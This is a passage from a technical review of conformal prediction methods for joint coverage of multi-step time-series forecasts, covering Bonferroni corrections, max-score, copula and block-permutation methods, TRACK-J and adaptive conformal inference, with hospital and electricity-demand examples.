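For $H=24$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the hospital needs at least 239 calibration paths. With exactly 239, it has to use the largest error recorded at each hour. With 1,000 paths it uses the fourth largest, so a few extreme patients still set the width for everyone. The hospital could allow more misses at some hours than at others, but this doesn't reduce the number of paths it needs. Every hour needs an allowance of at least $1/(n+1)$, and the 24 allowances can add up to at most 0.1.

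The correction is more conservative when the intervals tend to miss the same patients at different hours. If each hour's miss probability is exactly $\alpha/H$ and the misses are independent across hours, joint coverage is 90.5%, so the correction is barely conservative. With the same miss probability, joint coverage rises to 99.6% if the intervals miss the same patients at every hour. Most real paths lie between these two cases.

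CF-RNN had 94.0% joint coverage on the blood-count data, with an average interval width of 20.6, and 96.5% on the brain recordings, with an average width of 61.9. A network trained to predict quantiles directly gave narrower intervals, at 16.2 and 21.4, but its joint coverage was 89.3% on the blood counts and 48.0% on the brain recordings. Another common method, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, had joint coverage of 40.2% on the blood counts and 3.3% on the brain recordings.

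CF-RNN's joint coverage on the COVID-19 data was 89.7%, with an average width of 734 cases, but this result is harder to interpret because the experiment had only 100 calibration series. For $H=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula requires at least 499. With fewer, the intervals should be infinite, so the implementation must have used some finite substitute. If it used the largest of the 100 errors on each day, a union bound over the 50 days guarantees joint coverage of only about 50%. The observed coverage was much higher than that guarantee, presumably because the misses were concentrated in the same districts.

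### One score per path

The hospital can avoid splitting $\alpha$ by giving each patient a single score, the largest scaled error anywhere on the path. Let $e_{i,h}$ be the error for patient $i$ at hour $h$, and let $\sigma_h$ be a typical size of error at that hour. The score is

$$S_i=\max_{1\le h\le H}\frac{|e_{i,h}|}{\sigma_h}.$$

The hospital takes $\hat q$ from these scores as in the basic procedure and uses the interval $\hat y_h\pm\sigma_h\hat q$ for each hour. The next patient's whole path lies inside the band exactly when that patient's score is at most $\hat q$. Joint coverage is therefore at least 90%, by the same counting argument as for a single Wednesday.

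The smallest usable calibration set now has $1/\alpha-1$ paths, or nine at $\alpha=0.1$. But if the paths are independent, about 13% of calibration sets of that size give the hospital a realised joint coverage below 80%. A few hundred paths are still worth having, though neither number now has to grow with the horizon $H$.

With normal errors, plenty of data and a 24-hour path, splitting $\alpha$ puts the limits 2.87 standard deviations from the forecast. Using the maximum score puts them at 2.85 if the errors are independent. If every hour has the same scaled error, it puts them at 1.64, which makes the band 43% narrower than splitting $\alpha$ does. Nearly all the gain comes from dependence within the path, and the calibration scores account for that dependence without anyone having to model it.

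The scales $\sigma_h$ affect the shape of the band. If the hospital sets them all to 1, the hours with the largest errors determine $\hat q$, and the band is too wide at the others. Forecast errors typically grow with lead time, so the excess width is greatest in the first few hours. The hospital must fix the scales without using the errors of the calibration paths, but it can use the training paths. The training errors are probably too small, but this doesn't matter if they are too small by the same factor at every hour, because doubling every $\sigma_h$ halves $\hat q$ and leaves the band unchanged.

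The score can also be an average over the path instead of a maximum. For joint regions from a single series, He and Yang divide each squared error by a recent average of squared errors at the same lead time, then average the results over the path. This gives an ellipsoid instead of a box. For 24 independent normal errors, the 90% ellipsoid has about 1/400 of the box's volume. But it allows an error of up to 5.8 standard deviations in a single hour, twice the box's limit, if the forecasts for the other hours are accurate. The box is therefore better for a nurse who needs an upper limit for each hour. The ellipsoid is more useful for questions about the whole path, such as its total squared error.

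### Choosing the scales by optimisation

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the scales from data. They divide the calibration paths into a fitting set, which determines a weight $w_h$ for each lead time, and a certifying set, which determines the threshold. The weights play the role of $1/\sigma_h$, so a path's score is the largest value of $w_h|e_h|$. On the fitting set they solve

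$$\min_{w}\ \text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\Big(\max_h w_h|e_{i,h}|\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_h w_h=1,\quad w_h\ge 0 .$$

If the minimum is $C$, the interval at lead time $h$ has half-width $C/w_h$. Without the constraint on the sum, setting all the weights to zero would make $C$ zero. Cleaveland and colleagues first write the maximum with binary variables, which make the problem slow to solve when there are many paths and lead times. They then prove that dropping the binary variables leaves the minimum unchanged. In their pedestrian experiment, this reduced the average solving time from 0.53 to 0.21 seconds.

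Write $r_h=C/w_h$ for the half-widths. Since the weights sum to one, $C=1/\sum_h(1/r_h)$, so the program minimises the harmonic mean of the half-widths rather than their average. A very narrow interval lowers the harmonic mean more than a very wide one raises it. For two lead times, half-widths of 1 and 9 have a harmonic mean of 1.8, which is better under this objective than the 4 given by half-widths of 4 and 4, even though their average is 5 instead of 4. A user who cares mainly about late lead times may want a different objective. Changing the objective doesn't affect coverage, because the certifying set guarantees it for any weights that the fitting set produces.

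Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on simulated pedestrians and on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter, with a target of 95% joint coverage and 100 random splits of the data. For the pedestrians, with 20 steps over 2.5 seconds, coverage was 95.6%, compared with 99.5% for the Bonferroni correction. For the aircraft, with 25 steps over the same time, it was 95.3% compared with 99.3%. The optimised regions were smaller in both cases, especially for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian errors have longer tails, so the extreme quantiles in the Bonferroni correction enlarge the regions more. The number of paths probably contributed too, because with 646 pedestrian paths for calibration, the correction uses the largest error at every step.

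The fitting set can be small, and 50 paths were enough for the pedestrians. For the aircraft, increasing the fitting set from 100 to 400 of the 1,000 calibration paths made the regions slightly smaller. But it left fewer paths for certification, so the standard deviation of coverage rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

### Copula calibration

Dividing by a scale assumes that errors at different lead times have roughly the same shape once rescaled. An alternative is to convert each error to a percentile among past errors at the same lead time. The function that gives the probability that all $H$ percentiles stay below chosen limits $u_1,\dots,u_H$ is called a copula. It describes how errors at different steps depend on each other, separately from how large they are. Whatever the dependence, a copula $K$ satisfies

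$$1-H+\sum_{h=1}^{H}u_h\ \le\ K(u_1,\dots,u_H)\ \le\ \min_h u_h .$$

Setting every $u_h$ to $1-\alpha/H$ makes the left side equal to $1-\alpha$ and gives the Bonferroni correction again. That correction has to hold under the worst possible dependence, so estimating the actual copula should give smaller regions.

To do this, CopulaCPTS (Sun and Yu, 2022, *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*) uses half of the calibration paths to estimate the percentiles of the errors, then converts the errors of the other half to percentiles. It looks for the box whose limits have the smallest sum $u_1+\dots+u_H$ among those that contain the required fraction of the converted paths. Converting that box's limits back into errors gives the intervals.

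Sun and Yu state a finite-sample guarantee of joint coverage for independent paths, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that a new path's rank among the others is uniformly distributed. However, vectors of $H$ percentiles have no single order, and the method chooses its box using the same paths that are meant to establish its coverage. Suppose the percentiles are practically exact, the second half contains nine paths, and the 24 hourly errors are independent. At $\alpha=0.1$ the box must contain all nine paths, so the upper limit of the smallest box at each hour is the largest of the nine errors. A new error stays below each limit with probability 0.9, so the new path stays inside the box with probability $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%, rather than the 90% stated in the theorem.

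The problem fades when the second half has many more paths than the horizon has steps. It also disappears if the method uses the same percentile limit at every lead time. The score is then the largest percentile on the path, which is a single number with a proper rank, so the usual guarantee holds. Sun and Yu compared this version with the full search on five data sets and found little difference. Coverage was between 90.2% and 92.9% with a common limit and between 90.0% and 92.1% with separate ones. The common limit gave larger regions on three data sets and smaller regions on two. The simpler version seems the better choice, since it performs about as well and has a valid proof. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) explores a similar idea called Max-Rank, which builds a joint interval for two quantities from the worse of their two ranks.

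Percentiles need more data than scales do. An error larger than every error for the same hour in the half that defines the percentiles gets the top percentile however large it is, so the data give no finite limit for it. With 24 independent hours and about 230 paths in that half, roughly one new path in ten contains such an error. With far fewer paths, a 90% band with a common limit is therefore likely to be infinite. This requirement of about 230 paths is close to the 239 needed for the Bonferroni correction, though it falls when the hours are more strongly dependent.

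The main experiments used separate limits and a 90% target. The table compares their results with those of the Bonferroni correction applied to the same forecaster. For motion in two or three dimensions, region size is measured as an area or volume, which exaggerates the difference, so the last column converts each ratio into an equivalent ratio of radii or widths.

| Data | Steps | Joint coverage, Bonferroni | Joint coverage, copula | Copula region as share of Bonferroni region | Equivalent ratio of widths |
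|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, low noise | 25 | 97.3% | 91.3% | 55% (area) | 74% |
| Simulated particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5% | 90.6% | 91% (area) | 95% |
| Simulated drone | 10 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 53% (volume) | 81% |
| COVID-19 cases | 50 | 95.4% | 90.5% | 67% (width) | 67% |
| Car trajectories | 30 | 98.8% | 90.2% | 32% (area) | 57% |

The copula method's averages are all close to the target, but each comes from only three runs. On the COVID-19 data, where each half had 50 series, one of the three runs fell below 90%. Sun and Yu acknowledge that the method suits only problems with plenty of calibration data. They also scored paths by their total error across all steps, without scaling, and found the regions inefficient. This is consistent with the ellipsoid calculation above, because they measured the largest deviation the score allows at each step.

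The evidence on how the copula method's advantage changes with horizon is weaker. In the particle simulation, Sun and Yu report that the method reduced the area by 30% at 20 steps and by more than half at 25. In the drone forecasts at 1, 5 and 15 steps, its coverage was 90.1%, 89.8% and 90.1%, and its average volume was 0.01, 0.54 and 8.25. The Bonferroni regions were larger at the two longer horizons, at 0.80 and 18.82, but covered only 77.8% and 66.7%. With enough exchangeable paths, a Bonferroni correction should not fall that far below 90%. Those two figures equal 7/9 and 2/3, so the test may have used only a handful of paths, or the implementation may have had an error. Either way, the drone comparison is little help in judging the effect of horizon.

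Sun and Yu also extend a forecast beyond its original horizon by feeding predictions back into the network. They argue that the guarantee carries over to a stationary series if every window of $k$ steps has joint coverage of $1-\alpha$. Coverage of the longer path may be lower, because two overlapping windows with 90% coverage each guarantee only 80% for both together. Sun and Yu leave coverage over the whole extended horizon to future work. When they extended COVID-19 forecasts from 7 to 14 days, coverage was 88.2% if they reused the copula from the first week and 90.1% if they estimated it again for each window.

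### ConForME

*ConForME* (Galvão Lopes, Goubault and colleagues, 2024) also uses the dependence within a path to improve on CF-RNN, and proves a joint coverage guarantee. In principle, the probability that a path stays inside a band is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step given that the path has stayed inside so far. If the same few paths cause most of the misses, those conditional probabilities are high, and the later intervals can be narrower than with a Bonferroni correction.

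Galvão Lopes and colleagues tested ConForME on synthetic and real data. Its intervals were smaller than CF-RNN's in every test, by up to 52%, whether they compared the mean, smallest or largest interval over the horizon. Their experiments suggest that longer horizons would increase the gain, which is plausible because the Bonferroni correction uses more extreme quantiles as $H$ grows. But CF-RNN is a weak baseline when errors are strongly dependent. In that case, a maximum score with sensible scales can also give intervals over 40% narrower than CF-RNN's, so the improvement over CF-RNN does not show that ConForME beats this simpler method.

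### Paths that are harder to predict than others

Joint coverage is still an average over patients, so a band can miss too often for the patients who most need it, just as the utility's intervals could in heat waves. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) gives the example of pedestrians crossing a street at night, 90% of them sober and 10% drunk. Scales that depend only on lead time give every pedestrian a band of the same width. Separate thresholds for the two groups would help, but a car cannot detect in advance which group a pedestrian belongs to.

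Zhou and colleagues instead adjust the band as the path unfolds. They begin with adaptive conformal inference, one of the online methods that aim for long-run coverage. It works through a running miscoverage level $\alpha_t$, with the update

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next interval wider, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the adjustments faster. With this method alone, a path can still leave the band from time to time.

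To obtain joint coverage, Zhou and colleagues run the same procedure on every calibration path and score each path by the largest distance by which it leaves its own adaptive band. They take the usual conformal quantile of these scores and widen every interval of the new path's adaptive band by that quantile on both sides. Because they apply the same fixed rule to each path, the scores are exchangeable and joint coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. Another version, used in the main experiments, divides the distance by the interval's width, so that an erratic path also gets a larger extra margin.

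The user must fix $\gamma$ before calibration, for the same reason that the utility must not choose its forecaster on the calibration Sundays. Zhou and colleagues therefore use half of the calibration paths to choose $\gamma$ and the other half to certify the band. They also describe corrections that allow the same paths to be used for both steps. With 18 candidate values and 500 paths, the simpler correction allows for a coverage loss of about 6 percentage points, so the user would have to calibrate at roughly 96% to guarantee 90%. With that many paths, splitting them seems better.

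In simulations, Zhou and colleagues gave 10% of the paths ten times the noise variance of the others. They compared their adaptive method with CF-RNN and a scaled maximum score at horizons from 5 to 100 steps. All three reached 90% joint coverage. The maximum score had the lowest coverage on the difficult paths because its band was too narrow for them and too wide for the easy ones. The adaptive method had higher coverage on the difficult paths and narrower bands on average. The methods ranked in the same order in experiments on simulated pedestrians with 20 steps. In further tests, CopulaCPTS performed about as well as the scaled maximum score, which suggests that modeling the dependence between steps in detail does not help much when the main difference is between paths.

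CF-RNN covered most of the difficult paths, but only because its bands were too wide to be informative. They were this wide partly because there was too little calibration data. The experiments on horizon length used 500 of their 2,000 paths for calibration, which is too few for a finite 90% Bonferroni band beyond 50 steps. A 100-step band would need 999 calibration paths. The comparison is a fair test of what a user can do with 500 calibration paths, but the widths at long horizons don't show how CF-RNN would perform with enough data.

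The adaptive band is also designed for a different forecasting task, in which Zhou and colleagues issue each interval one step ahead, after observing the previous value. The hospital would learn its interval for hour 20 only at hour 19, although the guarantee would cover all 24 hours together. This suits a robot that can replan at every step, but not a ward that must decide at the end of the operation how many nurses it needs overnight. Zhou and colleagues note that their method extends to longer lead times and to forecasting a whole path at once. But a band for the whole path must be fixed before any of the new path's forecast errors are known, so it can adapt only to what the hospital knows about the patient when the operation ends.

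## How can a whole future path be covered when there is only one series?

The utility's three years of daily demand contain 1,089 seven-day paths, but neighbouring paths share six of their seven days, and only 156 paths fit end to end. For thirty-day paths, the numbers are 1,066 and 36. Even separate paths are not independent, since one hot week often follows another. The utility can still give each path a single score, such as its largest scaled error, but these scores aren't exchangeable. There are also too few separate paths for a 90% Bonferroni correction over thirty days, which needs 299 of them, or almost 25 years of data.

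Methods for a single series calibrate on dependent paths and give approximate coverage guarantees. These guarantees require assumptions about the series, and some also require an accurate forecaster.

### Permuting blocks of time

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, compare the coming path with earlier stretches of the same series. Suppose the utility has 693 days of demand and wants a region for the next seven. It appends a candidate path for the week to the record and fits its model to all 700 days. It then cuts the 700 days into 100 blocks of seven and rotates them, moving the oldest block to the end each time, so that every week takes a turn as the final one. The utility scores each rotation by the size of the residuals in its final week, for example the root of their sum of squares, which gives one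 score per week. The candidate stays in the region if more than 10% of these scores are at least as large as its own.

Rotation keeps the days within each block in order and breaks the series only where the newest day comes just before the oldest. This is similar to the switch of two runs behind Barber and Pananjady's switch coefficient. Rotating any of the 100 versions gives the same set of 100, so the threshold doesn't depend on which version is the real one. If the versions are exchangeable, the usual counting argument therefore gives at least 90% joint coverage with any model. The record must contain at least ten blocks, or no candidate can fail the test.

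For dependent series, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that coverage is approximately right under two conditions. First, the rotated scores computed from the true model's errors must have nearly the right distribution, which holds for stationary mixing series with many blocks. Each block must be at least as long as the horizon, so a longer horizon leaves fewer blocks in a record of fixed length and weakens this part of the guarantee. Second, the fitted model must give nearly the same scores as the true one.

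The bound is very sensitive to this second condition. For one-step forecasts with standard normal errors, if the fitted scores are within 0.01 standard deviations of the true ones, the bound allows a coverage loss of 38 percentage points, even before its other terms are counted. Reducing the discrepancy to 0.0001 standard deviations lowers this to about 3 points.

Actual performance seems much better. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a regression with 100 features and autoregressive errors, using series of 100 and 200 points. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target for a wide range of autoregressive coefficients and fell noticeably short only when the coefficient was very high. But they forecast one step ahead with blocks of length one, which makes the method the same as ordinary full conformal prediction. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether permuting blocks works for paths.

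With an autoregressive model, the residual for each day of a candidate path is its one-step error given the path's own earlier days. For a random walk, these residuals are the daily changes. If the shocks are normal and the score is the sum of squared residuals, the 90% region for seven days contains every path whose squared daily changes add up to at most about 12 times the shock variance. A path in this region can move up to about $3.5\sqrt h$ shock standard deviations by day $h$, so the limits widen with lead time without anyone setting a scale for each day.

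Finding the region takes a lot of computation. With 100 possible values per day, there are $10^{14}$ candidate weeks, and each needs its own model fit. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that a user can avoid the refitting by training the model once on early data and permuting only the rest.

### Allowing a few steps to miss

*JANET* (English, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2024) develops this split version for joint regions. The method fits the forecaster on the first part of the series and rotates blocks of the second part. Each rotation gives one path and one score, which is the $K$th largest of the scaled errors $|e_h|/\hat\sigma_h$ on that path. The interval at each lead time is $\hat y_h\pm\hat q\,\hat\sigma_h$, where $\hat q$ is the threshold from these scores.

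When $K=1$, the $K$th-largest score is the maximum, and the method is designed for joint coverage. For larger $K$, it controls the probability that at least $K$ steps fall outside their intervals, so it allows up to $K-1$ misses. With 24 independent normal errors and a 90% target, allowing two misses ($K=3$) reduces the limits from 2.85 to 1.99 standard deviations. If every step has the same scaled error, the limits are 1.64 for either choice of $K$, because the third-largest error equals the largest. The weaker guarantee suits a user who can tolerate a few misses anywhere on the path. It doesn't control which steps miss or by how much, so it wouldn't protect a utility that could run short on a single day.

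English and colleagues offer two ways to set the scales. One uses the standard deviation of the training errors at each lead time. The other predicts the size of the error from recent values of the series, so the region can widen when the predicted error is larger. In 1,000 simulations of a second-order autoregressive series with a 90% target and $K=1$, the fixed scales gave joint coverage of 87.6% at 6 steps and 87.9% at 24, and the history-dependent scales gave 88.7% and 88.6%. Both fell slightly short of the target, by about as much at 24 steps as at 6.

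They also forecast US gross domestic product four quarters ahead, using 48 quarters of history for each forecast and a target coverage of 80%. Coverage was 79% for $K=1$, 78% for $K=2$ and 81% for $K=3$. A bootstrap method, which repeatedly simulates and refits the series, performed similarly but took 91 minutes instead of 7. These percentages come from 100 overlapping windows. If the windows started one quarter apart, the forecasts span only about 25 years, and a coverage estimate from 25 independent years would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

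For a single series, English and colleagues adapt the theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues, including the condition that the fitted scores are close to those of an ideal model. The split version probably doesn't need this condition. Once the forecaster and scales are frozen, their scores can be treated as the ideal scores, and coverage then depends on whether past scores represent future ones. A poor forecaster would widen the region but not make it invalid.

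### Residual and weighted methods

Chen Xu and Yao Xie's methods EnbPI and SPCI average the forecasts of many models, each fitted to a random resample of the data, and calibrate on the residuals. EnbPI takes plain quantiles of past residuals. SPCI predicts the quantiles from recent residuals, so it can use any remaining dependence between errors. Wang and Hyndman class both with methods that replace exchangeability with assumptions about the distribution of the data. Forecast accuracy also matters, because the residuals approximate the true noise only if the forecasts are close to the true regression function.

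He and Yang tested EnbPI and SPCI one step ahead with a 90% target. On hourly output from a Texas wind farm, EnbPI covered 91.1% of outcomes and SPCI 74.6%. SPCI covered only 86% even in a simulation with independent normal errors of constant variance, where recent residuals carry no information about the next one. It may have fitted noise, or it may need different settings. Although EnbPI met the target overall, it covered only 73% of outcomes in one of four regions of the input data.

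*Flow-based Conformal Prediction for Multi-dimensional Time Series* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2026) builds joint regions for several quantities with a flow, a model that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. The paper reports much smaller regions than earlier methods at the target coverage, and states an exact finite-sample guarantee of marginal coverage. That guarantee must depend on further assumptions, because no method can guarantee coverage with bounded regions for every possible series when the next outcome could always fall outside.

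In *Conformal Multistep-Ahead Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Schlembach, Smirnov and Koprinska (2022) combine the Bonferroni correction of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues with the weighted quantiles of Barber and colleagues. They cut one series into windows, compute errors separately for each lead time and variable, and give recent errors more weight. Each interval has a miscoverage level of $\alpha/H$, a correction that covers the path of one variable. Covering $d$ variables together would require a level of $\alpha/(dH)$.

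They tested the method on Australian electricity data, forecasting 12 steps ahead from the previous 192 values. Two of the three variables shifted strongly during the test period, but the weighted intervals still reached their target coverage at confidence levels above 50%. In *Conformal multistep-ahead multivariate time-series forecasting* (2025), the group later proved a bound on the miscoverage rate.

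Weighting becomes harder to combine with a Bonferroni correction as the horizon grows. Under Barber and colleagues' rule, an interval is finite only if the weights of the old scores add up to at least $H/\alpha-1$. For 12 steps at 90% coverage, that minimum is 119. Weights that shrink by 1% per step add up to at most 99, so every interval would be infinite. A longer horizon therefore requires more weight on older errors, which may be the outdated ones the weights were meant to discount. Coverage losses also add up in a union bound. If drift lowers the coverage of each of 12 intervals by one percentage point, the guarantee for the whole path falls by 12 points.

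### TRACK-J

He and Yang avoid the Bonferroni correction by giving each path one score and calibrating on similar past situations. Their one-step-ahead method is TRACK, and the whole-path version is TRACK-J. TRACK-J assumes a stationary series and a forecaster that applies the same rule to the last $L$ observations at every forecast origin.

Errors at long lead times are usually larger, so TRACK-J divides each squared error by a recent average for the same lead time. For a forecast issued at $t$, this average is

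$$v_{t,h}=\frac1M\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}e_{t-m|t-m-h}^2 .$$

It uses the $M$ latest errors at lead time $h$, all of which the utility knows at time $t$. The path's score is

$$S_t=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{e_{t+h|t}^2}{v_{t,h}} .$$

A score near 1 means that the path's errors were about as large as usual for their lead times.

The threshold is a weighted quantile of past scores. The weights come from a kernel, a function that gives most weight to past origins where known inputs, such as tomorrow's forecast temperature, were close to their current values. Before a heat wave, the utility therefore calibrates mainly on the paths that followed other hot forecasts. The threshold $\hat q$ is the smallest value such that the scores at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight. TRACK-J then issues the region of all paths that satisfy

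$$\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{(y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h|t})^2}{v_{t,h}}\le\hat q .$$

This region is an ellipsoid centred on the forecast. Suppose $H=7$, the threshold is 1.8, and Wednesday's recent errors have a root mean square of 20 gigawatt-hours. Within the region, Wednesday's demand can then differ from its forecast by at most $20\sqrt{7\times1.8}\approx71$ gigawatt-hours, and it can differ by that much only if the forecasts for the other six days are perfect.

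Unlike Barber and colleagues' rule, TRACK-J does not add an infinite score for the future outcome. Its regions therefore stay finite when there are few similar days, but it has no exact guarantee even for exchangeable data.

He and Yang prove instead that coverage differs from $1-\alpha$ by at most

$$C\left\{n^{-\zeta/(2\zeta+d)}+\sqrt{\frac{M+L+2H}{n}}\right\},\qquad n=N-M-L-2H+2 .$$

Here $N$ is the length of the series and $n$ is the number of usable scores. The first term comes from having to learn how the score distribution changes with the $d$ inputs in the kernel. The exponent $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when that distribution changes more smoothly. The second term comes from dependence and overlap. The horizon counts twice because a score needs outcomes up to $H$ steps after its origin, and the scaling window uses forecasts issued up to $H$ steps before the outcomes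 they predicted.

The proof also requires mixing coefficients that fall faster than the inverse square of the gap, and inputs whose density is bounded away from zero over their range. It doesn't require an accurate forecaster. For a group of situations with probability $p$, the bound on the coverage error is $1/p$ times as large, or ten times as large for situations that occur a tenth of the time. He and Yang also bound coverage at almost every individual input value. Exact conditional coverage is impossible in general, so they assume smoothness and accept an error that shrinks with more data.

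### How the bound grows with the horizon

Suppose the utility's forecaster uses the last 100 days and its scaling window is 30 days, so $L=100$ and $M=30$. Without the constant $C$, the second term takes these values.

| Horizon $H$ (days) | $M+L+2H$ | Usable scores from 3 years | Dependence term, 3 years | Dependence term, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 965 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 144 | 953 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
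| 30 | 190 | 907 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 310 | 787 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 180 | 490 | 607 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Extending the horizon from one day to seven barely changes the term, because the forecaster's memory and the scaling window make up most of the sum $M+L+2H$. At longer horizons, $2H$ becomes the largest part, and the term grows roughly like $\sqrt H$. With only three years of data, it grows faster because the number of usable scores also falls. The effect of the horizon is clearer for a forecaster trained entirely on other data, which has $L=0$. Its three-year term rises from 0.17 at one day to 0.74 at 180 days. To keep the term constant as the horizon grows, the utility would need a record whose length grows in proportion to $M+L+2H$.

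These figures can't be read as coverage losses, because the constant $C$ depends on properties of the series that the utility doesn't know, such as how quickly dependence fades and how smoothly the scores vary with the inputs. At a horizon of seven days with three years of data, the dependence term would allow a coverage error of 39 percentage points if $C$ were 1, and 0.4 points if $C$ were 0.01. The bound gives the rate at which calibration gets harder, but the utility can't use it to choose a horizon.

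### Can any method do better?

He and Yang prove that no method of setting the threshold from past scores and inputs can guarantee a better rate than this across all scoring rules that use a window of span $D$ ($M+L+2H-2$ for TRACK-J) and all series that meet their assumptions. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the same order as their upper bound, capped at 1.

An example shows where the square root comes from. If each score is the largest value in a window of $D$ days, it can stay the same for many days as the window moves forward, so a record of $n$ scores has about as much information as $n/D$ independent ones. Estimating a quantile from $n/D$ independent scores gives an error of order $\sqrt{D/n}$.

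TRACK-J's score may be easier to calibrate than the worst score with the same span $D$. He and Yang construct scoring rules with this span whose dependence term is of order $\sqrt{s/n}$, for any whole number $s$ from 1 to $D$. When $s=1$, the long window doesn't worsen the rate. A forecaster fitted to 100 days usually changes little when one day leaves its window, so counting all 100 days probably overstates the dependence it creates. He and Yang therefore haven't shown that TRACK-J's actual calibration error must grow like $\sqrt H$.

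The lower bound also concerns a stricter measure than coverage, the probability that only one of the estimated and ideal regions contains the actual path. Thresholds that are too high offset those that are too low in marginal coverage but not in this measure, so the square-root rate doesn't contradict Barber and Pananjady's faster rate. Their result has no unknown constant, but the guarantee it gives here is weak. With 953 scores, it would limit the coverage loss to about 15 percentage points if the daily demand figures were independent and the utility used an ordinary unweighted conformal threshold with the same seven-day score.

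### Wind power and bicycle demand

He and Yang tested TRACK-J on hourly output from the wind farm and hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They forecast 3 and 10 hours ahead with random forests, refitted on the latest 100 hours, and scored forecasts from the last 2,000 origins of each series. They compared TRACK-J with an unweighted version of Schlembach and colleagues' Bonferroni method. They aimed for 90% joint coverage and also measured coverage within four parts of the input space. To compare sizes, they took the $H$th root of each prediction region's volume, which acts as an average width.

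| Data | Steps | Joint coverage, TRACK-J | Joint coverage, Bonferroni | Range over four regions, TRACK-J | Range over four regions, Bonferroni | TRACK-J size as share of Bonferroni size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 3 | 90.0% | 96.5% | 87.7–91.0% | 91.1–97.6% | 83% |
| Wind | 10 | 90.4% | 97.8% | 84.3–91.7% | 96.3–98.2% | 87% |
| Bicycles | 3 | 90.2% | 92.3% | 89.4–92.4% | 86.3–100% | 89% |
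| Bicycles | 10 | 89.5% | 90.8% | 88.4–97.0% | 87.6–100% | 98% |

TRACK-J's coverage was closer to the target overall and its prediction regions were smaller in all four tests, though both differences were small on the bicycle data at 10 hours. But on the wind data, the Bonferroni method's only fault was too much coverage, while TRACK-J's coverage fell to 84% in one region at 10 hours. A grid operator who cares more about avoiding misses than about narrow intervals might prefer the Bonferroni method for wind forecasts.

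An ellipsoid can also be smaller than a box. With 10 independent normal errors, the average width of a 90% ellipsoid is 15% smaller than that of a Bonferroni box, even without any weighting. As with the hospital's paths, the box is still better for a user who needs a separate limit for each hour.

Simulations show more clearly what the kernel weights contribute. When the noise depended on the inputs, the Bonferroni method's coverage at 3 steps fell to 82% in the noisiest region, while TRACK-J's was 90%. At 10 steps, the Bonferroni method covered 88% there, leaving much less undercoverage to correct. The forecaster knew only the first step's inputs, which gave no information about the noise at later steps because the inputs were independent over time. Matching on current conditions probably helps at long horizons only if those conditions persist or the user can forecast them.

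The weights can also make some regions extremely large, because a single extreme score can determine the threshold when few past situations resemble the current one. In a simulation with changing volatility and 3 steps, TRACK-J's median size was 32, but its mean was 113, compared with 39 for the Bonferroni method.

TRACK-J's overall coverage barely changed between 3 and 10 steps in any of these experiments. This is weak evidence about long horizons, because the forecaster already used 100 observations. Going from 3 to 10 steps adds only 14 to $M+L+2H$, which would raise the dependence term by about 5% with a scaling window of 30.

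## What can be guaranteed when the process changes and outcomes arrive late?

The guarantees for a single series depend on assumptions such as stationarity or slow drift, which the utility can't fully check. Online methods don't need these assumptions, but they guarantee only long-run coverage. The outcome of a forecast made several days ahead also arrives late, which weakens the guarantee for short records.

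### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the method that Zhou and colleagues ran along each path. Suppose the utility forecasts demand one day ahead every evening. Instead of always using the 90% quantile of its past scores, it uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile, with the level $\alpha_t$ following the same update as before:

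$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Gibbs and Candès started the level at $\alpha_1=\alpha=0.1$ and used a step size of $\gamma=0.005$. A miss ($\text{err}_t=1$) then lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit ($\text{err}_t=0$) raises it by 0.0005, so one miss for every nine hits leaves it unchanged. A level of zero or below gives an infinite interval, and a level of one or above gives an empty set.

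The proof first shows that the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If the level falls below zero, the next interval is infinite and can't miss, so the level rises again. A single miss lowers the level by less than $\gamma$, which gives the lower bound. A similar argument gives the upper bound.

Adding up the updates from the first forecast to the $T$th cancels all the levels in between, which gives

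$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha T=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the number of misses above the target. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the right side is $0.105/0.005=21$, so the miss rate exceeds 10% by at most $21/T$. This is 5.8 percentage points after a year of nightly forecasts and 2.1 points after 1,000 nights. The limit in the other direction is $181/T$, because the level starts at 0.1, which is farther from 1 than from 0. The intervals can therefore stay too wide for much longer than too narrow.

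This argument uses only arithmetic, so it holds even if the forecaster is poor, the process changes, or an adversary sees each interval before choosing the outcome. But it concerns average coverage over forecasts the utility has already scored, not the chance that tomorrow's interval will contain tomorrow's demand.

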